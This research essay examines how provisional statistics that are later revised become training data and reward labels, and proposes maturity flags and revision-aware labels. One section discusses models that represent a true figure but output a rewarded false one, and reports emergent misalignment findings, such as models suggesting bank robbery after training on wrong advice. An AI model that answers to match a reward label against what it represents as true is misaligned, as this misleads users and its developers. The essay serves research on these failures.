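In earthquake markets, the label can depend heavily on the rules. The USGS often updates magnitudes within hours and sometimes days, and an update can move a magnitude across a contract's threshold. Meenaktshi and Dey reported for Reuters that the USGS first put an August 2025 earthquake in the Drake Passage at magnitude 8, then lowered it to 7.5.

Three sets of rules would treat a revision like this one differently:

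| Rule | Figure that counts | Would the earthquake count as magnitude 8 or above? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest magnitude within seven days | The highest from any listed agency, even if it later changes | Yes |
| Daily check at 10:00 a.m. | The USGS magnitude at the check | Only if the check came before the revision |
| 24-hour wait | The latest magnitude after the wait | No |

The first rule comes from Kalshi's *EARTHQUAKEAREA*, a contract for earthquakes in a particular region. The rule takes the highest of several agencies' values, so its labels will tend to be above the reviewed magnitude. The second comes from Kalshi's *How strong of an earthquake will occur before Jun 1, 2026?* (2026), which also ignores revisions after expiration. Under this rule, a label's maturity depends on what time the earthquake strikes. Seismologists have half an hour to improve the estimate before the check if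 it strikes at 9:30 a.m., but almost a day if it strikes at 10:30.

The 24-hour wait comes from Polymarket, another large prediction market. There, someone proposes a result, other users can dispute it, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed cases. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a summary of past decisions, describes the wait for a market on earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above.

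The guide also discusses the market "Megaquake before August?", where a user proposed a result shortly after the USGS reported a large enough earthquake. It says the proposer acted too early, because a later revision of any size could be grounds for a dispute. It doesn't mention a formal dispute over a revised magnitude, or a result reversed by one. If the earthquake was the one off Kamchatka on July 29, 2025, which fits the market's dates, revisions raised its magnitude from 8.0 to 8.8 without changing the answer.

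A downward revision did matter for the next month's market, which asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or greater would occur in August 2025. The Drake Passage earthquake met that threshold until the USGS lowered its magnitude. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, shows "No" last trading at 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain that the revised magnitude would count.

On Polymarket, the timing of a proposal can also determine which figure becomes the label. According to the guide, voters generally prefer final data if a market's rules don't specify a version. But they may accept a proposal that was valid when submitted, even if contradictory information appears later. They have to consider any that appeared before the proposal. Two markets with identical wording could therefore end with different labels because one user submitted a proposal sooner.

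### How forecasting datasets handle revisions

OpenForesight, a large open dataset for training forecasters, takes its labels from news articles. To build it, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) started with about 248,000 articles from five news organisations. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article and copied the answers word for word from the text. A second model removed questions that the article didn't clearly answer and rewrote those that gave the answer away.

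This method is weak for revised figures, since one article usually reports one estimate. But Chandak and colleagues also removed questions with numerical answers, which cut the collection from 150,500 questions to 62,279. A further cut by date left 52,183. OpenForesight should therefore contain few labels like "1.4 percent" or "4,200".

Some revisions could still make a label wrong, because an answer that is a name can depend on a number. Suppose an article reports that the northern river had the highest peak in the country in January, at 4,200, ahead of another river at 3,900. The answer to "Which river will have the highest peak in January?" is then the northern river. If the agency later lowers the northern river's peak to 3,600, the correct answer becomes the other river. Chandak and colleagues check each answer against its source article, so their check can't detect a later correction.

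Dates can also be wrong. News articles sometimes report an event late, so the model that writes the questions also proposes a date by which the answer was known. The dataset uses the earlier of that date and the article's publication date. Chandak and colleagues checked the dates of their test questions further, partly by hand, but left those in the training data alone because of the cost. A wrong date makes it harder to tell which estimate an answer came from.

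The newer forecasting system *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Polymarket. It trained a model on 1,028 events, most of them forecast on several dates before the outcome. At each date, the model could search only articles already available. Training raised its accuracy on new events from 41.6 to 50.5 percent and lowered its average Brier score, adapted for questions with several possible outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626.

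Ye and colleagues score every forecast against the event's outcome, as determined by the question's resolution criterion. Their labels therefore depend on Polymarket's rules and on how its voters apply them. If the outcome depends on a statistic, a revision published after the market closes doesn't change the label. The unrevised label is correct for a model that reads the criterion and learns to forecast the market's result, but it leads to errors when a user asks the trained model what really happened, or will happen, and the model answers as if the question were about the market.

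In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used market prices as labels in the main experiment, after an earlier experiment with final outcomes had worked less well. Levy argues that a single outcome is a noisy label, because a forecaster who correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of showing a six will look wrong whenever a six comes up. The labels were the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, with a price of 30 cents treated as a probability of 30 percent. After this training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did.

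Market prices reduce the noise from chance but don't solve the revision problem. Traders make money by predicting how the exchange will settle a contract, so if the contract settles on the first release, the price is a forecast of that release rather than the revised value.

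## Whether this counts as misalignment

The claim that provisional data cause misalignment rests on five premises:

1. Training corpora contain provisional values that have lost their maturity flags.
2. Language models come to believe some of these values.
3. The errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out.
4. Reward labels from provisional records reinforce the errors.
5. A system that earns rewards for matching a record instead of the truth is misaligned.

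The evidence only partly supports the first four. No one seems to have published a count of unlabelled provisional values in corpora or of superseded reward labels. Most copied first releases are systematic errors only within the documents about one event.

The fifth premise is too broad. Every reward label is a record, and even an approved record may be wrong, as the Skagit flood's was for decades. Under this premise, every model that learns from reference answers would therefore be misaligned. It is easier to defend a narrower premise, that a system is misaligned if it has learned to follow the record even when the record is wrong, and its developers wouldn't want it to.

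In the January flood example, 4,200 was the best estimate available in February, so a developer who wanted the truth would have chosen it as the label. Once the agency approves 3,600, the developer wants that answer, but the rewards favour 4,200. Whether the model is now misaligned depends on what it learned from the rewards.

### Three reasons a model might answer 4,200

- **False belief.** The model's internal states and its answers both favour 4,200, and it would also use 4,200 to size a bridge.
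- **Unjustified confidence.** The model states 4,200 as settled, although the documents it learned from disagree or call the figure provisional.
- **A learned aim of matching the label.** The model internally represents 3,600 as the river's flow but answers 4,200 because that answer earned rewards.

The learned aim is the hardest to establish, because a model can represent one answer and give another for other reasons. Researchers look for such mismatches with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read something from a model's internal states, such as whether an answer is correct. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a certain book, and measured

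knowledge = share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher

They calculated this first with scores from the models' output probabilities and then with scores from the probe. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe's scores in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had not trained the models to give wrong answers, so a model could represent 3,600 and output 4,200 without having learned to match a label.

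The cause can also be simple. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe scored 0.96 at telling valid from invalid conclusions, where guessing scores 0.5, but the difference between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" already scored 0.89. The model was strongly biased towards "yes", and a single numerical correction for this bias raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Before anyone concludes that a model is holding back 3,600, they should check whether its output probabilities already show it.

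Output probabilities are less useful for detecting unjustified confidence in a widely repeated error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that confidence measures based on a model's output scored only 0.44 to 0.64 at separating right from wrong answers about common misconceptions, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. On most ordinary questions the two did about equally well. A widely copied first release resembles a misconception, so a model's output might show no doubt about 4,200. But the probes learned from correctly labeled examples, and a developer using superseded labels would train a probe to treat 4,200 as correct.

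To test for a learned aim, a researcher could take a model whose probe favours 3,600 and change how the prompt describes the scoring. If told that the grader now uses the agency's reviewed record, a model with a fixed habit will still answer 4,200, while one that aims to match the label should switch to 3,600. The researcher could also ask the model to size a bridge, without mentioning a grader. A label-matching model might use 3,600 there, so it could serve the engineer well and still answer 4,200 whenever it expected to be scored.

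### Which definitions cover which failure

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three meanings of alignment. In the first, a system is misaligned if its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect, which covers every wrong number. In the second, it is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful social trends, and unreliable training data is one of the causes the paper lists. The third concerns systems that optimise for undesirable effects in the real world, with AI takeover as the main worry.

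*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reserves "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent. It calls harm caused unknowingly a mistake. A model that internally represents 3,600 but outputs 4,200 fits this definition of misalignment if harm results, since one of the paper's examples is an AI that gives confident answers it knows to be incorrect.

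Their treatment of false beliefs is less clear. They use "know" so broadly that it covers any cause within the system or its training, including incorrect data and rewards. Read literally, this would include a false belief from a superseded label. But their example of a mistake is an AI that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and a model that has only seen 4,200 is in much the same position.

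The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. This can happen when training uses an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. In one experiment the report describes, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that the systems' answers were correct but no better at giving correct answers. A superseded label is also an imperfect proxy, but a model can learn a wrong number from it without acquiring a goal.

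Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They associate bias with misalignment. Suppose a model answers 4,200 in a share p of its replies and 3,600 in the rest. With squared errors,

- bias² = 600² × p²
- variance = 600² × p × (1 − p)
- variance as a share of total error = 1 − p

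If the model always outputs 4,200, all its error is bias. If it outputs 4,200 a quarter of the time, three quarters of the error is variance. A consistent false belief and a consistent wrong aim produce the same answers, so this measure can't distinguish them.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), defines misalignment most narrowly, as malicious intent to harm or control people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

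| Definition | False belief | Unjustified confidence | Aim of matching the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues: competent output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jha and colleagues: social trends | If it worsens one | If it worsens one | If it worsens one |
| Jha and colleagues: takeover | No | No | Not for a flood figure |
| Shah and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it causes harm |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Yes |
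| Hägele and colleagues | If consistent | If consistent | If consistent |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No |

The fifth premise therefore holds best for a model that has learned to match the label, which is also the failure with the least evidence. A plain false belief clearly counts as misalignment only under definitions broad enough to include most factual errors, and under those definitions, calling a model misaligned adds little to calling it wrong.

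### Can harmless errors cause worse behaviour?

A wrong river flow would matter more if learning it changed how a model behaved elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) limits the term to misaligned behaviour outside the subject of the training data that isn't simply a loss of ability. A model that learned one wrong flow and then got other rivers wrong would not meet this definition.

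Training on wrong advice can cause emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code can. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. When one model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with graders that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment in a different model.

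The share of wrong data needed to produce misalignment varies widely. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent wrong answers for health and 75 percent for code. At 5 percent, behaviour had not changed, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports substantial dishonesty with 1 to 5 percent misaligned examples, and finds that subtle, plausible inaccuracies can also increase dishonesty.

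The choice of examples also matters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5 percent of the harmful data led to misalignment rates of up to 60 percent, while another of the same size led to only 20 percent. Adding harmless data may not remove the problem, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that it can leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

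The experiment closest to the flood example is in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers used false but otherwise harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and trained a 27-billion-parameter model on each level. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution gave 110 and a very wrong one gave 240. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of unrelated test questions. After training on the most extreme ones, it did so on more than 60 percent.

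They then trained the model on one false fact at a time, using 12 events for which it had strongly preferred the true outcome. After training, it stated the false version every time, but a probe showed that it still represented some of the true ones. The more strongly it represented the true version, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. One fact, about Pluto, didn't fit the pattern. When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the model came to believe it more and became less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts.

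If this carries over to revised statistics, a model that has read mostly 4,200 and then earns rewards for 4,200 is at little risk, because the rewarded answer matches what it learned. The risk is greater for a model that has learned the reviewed value. For example, if a model has learned that the Kamchatka earthquake had a magnitude of 8.8 but an old reward label gives 8.0, training would push it to state a number that it represents as false. Cleaning the corpus without updating the labels could make this mismatch more common.

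Corrections might cause the same problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update looks like a false fact to a model if it contradicts what the model knows. A model that believes 4,200 might learn to answer 3,600 without coming to believe it. They did not test such corrections. They also studied models from only two families, and used supervised training on question-and-answer pairs instead of reinforcement learning.

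Honestly mistaken numbers resemble this data in some ways. They are plausible, stated confidently and harmless to read, so content filters would probably miss them. In *Knowingly Wrong*, a safety filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset. But most first releases are only mildly wrong, and a model is unlikely to hold a strong contrary belief about a minor river. A reporter covering the flood also gives the 4,200 figure in good faith, alongside calculations that agree with it. This is closer to the coherent false world than to an instruction to assert something untrue.

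The data also differs in form. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect weakens as test prompts become less similar to the training data, as measured in the original model's internal representation. Changing the format, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. Flow tables and news stories look little like the conversations in these experiments, although reward questions are closer.

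First releases are unlikely to make a model broadly malicious at realistic shares of the training data, but none of these experiments used revised statistics. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on first releases and another on reviewed values for the same events, then comparing their behaviour on unrelated questions.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

A false belief can still do harm even if a model's aims don't change. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a guessing game to trace how false facts affected later decisions. They trained eight models on false statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and matching models on the true versions. In the game, the model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used only those answers to pick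 a capital from eight city cards.

When asked directly, the misinformed models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of comparisons. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matching models. But accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because some models' answers became inconsistent and led the rule to pick a third city.

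Correcting a fact did not always repair the decisions. In one study, some models were first trained on false statements in place of the true ones. After further training on the truth, these models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but the rule found it in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly below chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent after the same corrective training, and models that had first seen both the true and the false statements scored 82.7 percent. A real corpus that contains both 4,200 and 3,600 is closer to this last, milder case.

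Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts claiming more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers asked the models how many people faced such charges and checked whether each answer was above 50 and above 100. As training continued, the number of answers giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but the number of failed threshold checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Models trained on neutral text also failed 68 times, so the posts explain only part of the errors.

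A flood figure could persist in the same way. Suppose an engineer will raise a bridge if the peak was above 4,000. A model that no longer outputs 4,200 but still associates the event with an exceptional flood might output 4,300, and the engineer would raise the bridge unnecessarily. A developer who searched the model's answers for "4,200" would miss the error. However, the bushfire posts were misinformation, and a statistic that was later revised may have a weaker lasting effect on a model.

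### Objections

Most revisions to many series, such as the unemployment rate, are small, which is a good reason to doubt that first releases cause emergent misalignment. But even a small revision can change the outcome of a decision that depends on a threshold, and some revisions are large, such as the downward revisions to US job growth made in August 2025.

A model with web access can find 3,600 on the agency's page, which solves much of the problem for people who ask about a well-documented number. But a model that is confident in 4,200 may not search, and the agents that searched old Treasury bulletins often stopped at the first plausible figure. Web access also can't fix a superseded reward label.

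Data-quality research already covers much of this. Gracia tested models on officially corrected passages, Zhu and Kang measured the damage from wrong reward labels, and Crane and colleagues directly compared first releases with final values. Safety researchers have also identified the general problem. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data and rewards as causes of misalignment, and Wang and colleagues warn that poor data quality could cause it in practice.

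None of these studies treats maturity as a property of its own. Two schemes for classifying conflicts between sources have no category for revisions, the developers of FineWeb and Dolma 3 do not report how many provisional values they kept, and the experiments on reward labels did not use superseded statistics. "Overlooked" is therefore a reasonable description of lost maturity flags and superseded labels, though too strong for bad data in general. Even this claim needs some caution, because developers keep much of their data work secret and may have checked their labels against later releases without publishing the results.

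## Ways to keep maturity information in training

Developers could preserve maturity information at any stage between an agency's database and a reward label. Official statistics and health records have standard status codes, but Croissant, a widely used format for describing machine-learning datasets, has no field for data maturity. Researchers have found that putting labels before training text can help a model learn. They have tried web addresses, topics and quality scores, but apparently not maturity flags.

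### Status codes and dataset descriptions

Statistical agencies and central banks exchange data in a standard called SDMX. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) provides a status code for each value. P means provisional, for a value that the publisher almost certainly expects to revise. V means unvalidated, E means estimated and A means normal. A program would receive the invented January peak as "4,200, P" and wouldn't need to look for a footnote.

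If software drops an SDMX status code, a provisional value (P) can be mistaken for a normal one (A), because a program may treat a value without a code as A unless the data provider has made the code mandatory. In November 2025, SDMX added codes for an unknown or unavailable status, which would be a better default for training data. The list has no code for a revised value, and R means that a figure leaves out some subcategories.

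The *Current Build Code System* of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has the codes "preliminary", "final" and "amended", the last for an observation that someone changed after it was final. NASA's data catalogue has an optional field, DataMaturity, that takes one value for a whole dataset, such as "Provisional" or "Validated", so it can't mark one unreviewed reading among thousands of reviewed ones.

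A dataset from a machine-learning repository may come with a Croissant file, which describes the data in machine-readable form. *Croissant* (2024) reports that the repositories supporting the format hold hundreds of thousands of datasets. Version 1.1 of the format, defined in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), includes dates, a version number and a yes-or-no field called isLiveDataset for data that keep changing. None of these shows whether anyone has reviewed a value. For example, isLiveDataset can be true for a dataset that contains only reviewed figures and false for an old copy of provisional ones.

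A publisher could put maturity flags in a Croissant file. The format allows an annotation for every value in a column and accepts terms from outside vocabularies. A river agency could annotate its flow column with status codes, such as P for provisional, and refer to SDMX for their meaning. But MLCommons leaves users of the file to interpret outside terms, so a program without SDMX support might ignore the codes.

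Croissant's version numbers may also fail to reflect revisions. MLCommons gives the example of a share-price dataset with one file per year. Changing a past year's file should lead to a new version number, but adding data to the current year's file should not. If the agency lowered the January peak to 3,600 in October of the same year, it would be changing existing data in the current year's file, and the guidance doesn't clearly require a new version number for that.

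Even a dedicated maturity field would help only if publishers filled it in. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which presents a program that extracts Croissant metadata, reports how often each field has a value in two reference collections. The shares are 100 and 8 percent for isLiveDataset, and 26 and 21 percent for the period in which the data were collected.

### Cleaning text without losing the flags

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) notes that developers systematically discard timestamps and sources before training. A separate field for the date and status would help with filtering, but they must be in the text itself for the model to learn from them.

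An extractor could write status codes out as words and put them before the number, turning "January 14, 4,200, P" into "January 14, provisional flow 4,200". It would need a list of codes for each agency, since A means different things in USGS, Argo and SDMX files. Filters that delete short lines and headings could keep those containing words such as "provisional" and "preliminary".

When software removes near-duplicates, it could keep the most mature version. Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled page, which only partly solves the problem. It would be better for the software to compare status first, then favor the agency's own page, then the later publication date, and use the crawl date only if everything else is missing. The software could also record pairs of pages that describe the same date but differ in a number, which would give developers a list of possible revisions to check.

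Keeping only the later version makes 3,600 a more likely answer to a plain question, but the model may be unable to answer questions about what officials knew in February. Keeping both versions with flags could preserve that history. If developers can label only some documents, they should start with the provisional ones, because the frequency calculation predicts that labelling only approved records makes answers to plain questions worse.

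### Putting labels before the text

In metadata conditioning, developers place information about a document before its text during pretraining. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the name of the document's website, such as "en.wikipedia.org". They calculated the loss only on the document's text, so the model could use the name to predict the text but wasn't trained to predict the name. They left the names out for the last 10 percent of training because users don't normally supply them.

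A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of documents labeled with their web addresses, matched the average benchmark score of a model trained on 240 billion tokens without the labels. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes also worked, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A maturity flag could similarly group documents by how far their figures have progressed through review.

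Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi couldn't reproduce this result with their own data and tests. They did find a similar benefit from putting full web addresses before 90 percent of the documents throughout training, but none from quality scores. With the addresses, their 1.5-billion-parameter model matched a baseline trained on 100 billion tokens after training on 60 billion. The gain appeared when each test question came after five worked examples, but there was almost none without the examples.

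*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then tried more detailed labels in the same set-up. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score in tenths of a point | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed types | 46.7 |
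| Topic and format, unlimited types | 47.3 |

A model trained with the detailed quality score matched the baseline after 60 billion tokens, as did one trained with the web address, but using both together brought no further gain. The three-level score did help a little when it was placed after the text and the model was trained to predict it, with an average of 47.1.

A flag that says only "provisional" or "reviewed" is as coarse as the labels that failed, so it may not speed up training. A label such as "second estimate, released March 13, 2026" would be more detailed. But these benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, so a coarse flag could still help a model distinguish 4,200 from 3,600 without raising its average score.

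Metadata can also make a model worse. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Labels before half the strings gave some or all of the five choices that defined the grammar. They then gave each model the start of an unlabeled string and checked whether it completed the string correctly.

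| Choices shown in the labels | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed labels had not learned to identify the grammar from a short string. With more symbols, they matched or outperformed the model without labels. The losses may be smaller on real text, which is much less regular. But "What was the peak flow in January?" is a short prompt, and most users won't add a status.

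Gao and colleagues end training with an unlabelled phase to prepare the model for prompts without labels. If the labels were maturity flags, this phase would train the model on many unflagged copies of the provisional value, 4,200. Developers could avoid this by using flagged provisional records earlier in training and leaving them out of the final phase wherever a reviewed value exists.

Dates have been used as labels for longer. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that models trained with the time of each text were easier to update. Further training on new text took 30 times fewer steps than retraining from scratch, gave similar performance and did not damage older knowledge. None of these experiments used maturity flags, and a date shows how old a figure is but not whether anyone has reviewed it.

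### Models trained only on text up to a date

Some researchers avoid later information altogether by training only on text from before a given date. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced a series of such models. It points out that training an existing model further on old text doesn't have the same effect, because that model has already been trained on later text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to build a series with less compute, by starting each year's model from the previous year's.

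These models suit studies of past decisions, like Orphanides' work on the Federal Reserve, but they don't separate provisional records from curated ones. A model with a February cutoff would be trained on only the 4,200 value for the January flood, alongside reviewed peaks from earlier years, and the cutoff would not mark the 4,200 as provisional. A model with a December cutoff would be trained on both values.

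The models also lose capability. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents versions that follow instructions, including one trained only on text up to 1999, and reports that the limit makes them perform worse than contemporary models. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that models do worse on text further in time from their training data, and that the loss is greater for later text than for earlier.

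*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on old text, scored 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94.4 for Kimi K3. It scored 87.7 for fitting the right date, between Gemini's 76.7 and Kimi's 94.8. Training only on old text probably explains only part of the knowledge gap, because Qwen2.5 7B, a small model trained on modern text, scored just 25.5 for knowledge.

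### Reward labels that allow for revision

Developers also need a rule for reward labels that may be revised. The table shows three options for the January flood.

| Option | Label | When it is available | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the vintage into the question | 4,200, for "What peak did the agency's site show on February 14?" | At once | A saved copy of the record |
| Wait for the final value | 3,600 | After approval | Time, and a way to check the status |
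| Use a distribution of likely later values | A range of values around 3,630 | At once | A history of similar revisions |

Stating the data's vintage in the question is the simplest option, because a later revision can't make the label wrong. But an engineer wants to know the river's actual flow, so the dataset would also need questions that ask for the best current estimate.

For those questions, the developer can wait, or estimate how the first release will probably change. A July 2026 method does the second for economic data. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, fits a line to past revisions:

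revision = month effect + slope × first release + error

The revision is the later value minus the first release. The month effect allows for seasonal differences, and the slope allows large first releases to be revised by more or less than small ones. The method assumes that the next revision will follow the same pattern as past ones. Adding the predicted revision to the first release gives the centre of a distribution for the later value. The width of that distribution depends on how many past revisions there are and how far they lie from the fitted line.

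Suppose the river agency has kept both values for eight earlier January peaks, all affected by ice:

| First release | Reviewed value | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,250 | −250 |
| 1,900 | 1,440 | −460 |
| 2,300 | 2,010 | −290 |
| 2,700 | 2,220 | −480 |
| 3,100 | 2,780 | −320 |
| 3,500 | 2,860 | −640 |
| 3,900 | 3,380 | −520 |
| 4,300 | 3,740 | −560 |

The best-fitting line has a January effect of −150 and a slope of −0.1. For a first release of 4,200, it predicts a revision of −150 − 420 = −570, and so a reviewed value of 3,630. With only eight records, the 90 percent range is wide, from about 3,390 to 3,870.

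The developer could then reward each answer with the probability that the reviewed value will be within 100 of it. An answer of 3,600 gets a reward of 0.53, 3,900 gets 0.10, and 4,200 gets 0.004. If 12 of the model's 16 answers are 3,600 and four are 4,200, each 3,600 gets an advantage of +0.58 and each 4,200 gets −1.73. This exactly reverses the effect of the superseded label, and the developer can do it months before the agency approves the record.

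The model could also answer with a range, which the developer would score once the reviewed value is out. Kuang uses a penalty called the interval score, which for a 90 percent range is

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the value, if the value is outside it

For a reviewed value of 3,600, a range of 3,390 to 3,870 has a penalty of 480, which is its width. A range of 4,100 to 4,300 is narrower but misses the reviewed value by 500, so its penalty is 200 + 20 × 500 = 10,200. A model that is too confident in the first release therefore receives a much larger penalty.

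A third possibility is to let the model decline to answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above one half. An answer of 3,600, with a 0.53 chance of being right, would barely qualify. Pham and Tran also show that when a model's memory and a retrieved document disagree, a fixed rule such as "trust the document" does worse overall than a decision that allows for how often such documents are right. They supplied the true share of correct documents in their tests, but a developer would have to estimate it for old news stories and agency pages.

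### How far past revisions can be trusted

Kuang tested the method on 134 later releases of US inflation data, and the method's 90 percent ranges contained 118 of them, or 88 percent. The predictions were made before the first release, so the ranges also had to cover the error in forecasting that release. The tests are therefore only an indirect check of how well the method would work for building labels after a first release.

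Longer histories lowered the penalty. For core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the average penalty was 2.67 with all available revisions and 5.03 with only those that had a matching forecast. But older data can also raise the penalty if the pattern has since changed. In a simulation, adding 200 older records lowered it from 4.01 to 3.86 when they followed the current pattern, and raised it to 5.02 when they followed a different one. If the river agency had recently improved its handling of ice, for example, the eight old revisions would make the predicted value too low.

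The method also needs the old first releases. ALFRED has them for GDP, but developers would have to start saving provisional river flows themselves. GDP is revised both up and down, and the distribution would probably centre near the first release. The label would then give partial credit to nearby answers without moving the best answer far.

A model might also learn the wrong rule from such labels, such as subtracting 570 from every reported flood. Developers could reduce this risk by including rivers without ice and by replacing each distribution with the reviewed value once it exists.

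### What waiting and exclusion cost

Waiting for reviewed values removes the recent questions that developers need to train forecasters. Suppose a model's training data end on January 31 and reward training starts in June. If river records take 240 days to approve, even a flood on February 1 would have no final label until late September. Kuang had to leave 20 inflation figures out of the evaluation because the annual update had not yet appeared. Final values of the Dst index take years to appear.

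Excluding provisional records from the corpus has a similar drawback, since they may be the only data for the latest months. A model trained without them would have no information about last month's flood, which is worse for most users than an estimate with a warning. Early data can even be better for training a system that will run on early data, as Rüdisser and colleagues found for solar storms.

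Some records, such as certain USGS readings and most of UniProt's proteins, may never be curated, so waiting for approval could exclude them indefinitely. A sensible default is to keep these records with their flag and remove provisional copies only where a reviewed value has replaced them.

### An experiment on maturity flags

Researchers could test maturity flags in Fan and colleagues' set-up, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of web text. They would add documents about 3,000 invented rivers, split into six groups of 500. Most rivers would have 80 documents giving a provisional peak and 20 giving the reviewed one, all worded differently. Half the revisions would go up and half down, so that the model couldn't simply learn to prefer the lower number. At 150 tokens per document, this would add about 39 million tokens, or 0.04 percent of the corpus.

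The frequency calculation predicts how likely the model is to give the provisional value when the question mentions no status:

| Group | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| No flags | 80% |
| "Provisional" before the number in 60 of the 80 documents | 50% |
| "Provisional" after the number in 60 of the 80 | 80% |
| "Approved" before the number in 15 of the 20 | 94% |
| "Provisional" before the number in 60 of the 80 and, wrongly, in 15 of the 20 | 80% |
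| Only the 20 documents with the reviewed value | 0% |

The last group shows whether the model can learn a river's peak from 20 documents at all. The group with wrong flags controls for the effect of the extra word. It should have its own training run, because wrong flags could weaken the meaning of the flags in the other groups. With 500 rivers per group, the standard error of each share would be about two percentage points or less, which is small enough to distinguish 50 percent from 80 percent.

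The researchers would ask about each peak in several wordings to check that the answers are consistent, then ask for the first reported value and the approved value. They would also ask whether a bridge of a given height needs raising, to test decisions as well as recall. In a separate run, they would put each river document's status before it as metadata and compare the model's general benchmark scores, with and without worked examples, to detect the kind of harm Higuchi and colleagues found.

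The researchers could test whether the model had learned what the flags mean by training it briefly on new rivers, with one flagged document for each value. Frequency alone would then favour neither value. If the model mostly answered a plain question with the reviewed value, it would have learned to give approved records more weight.

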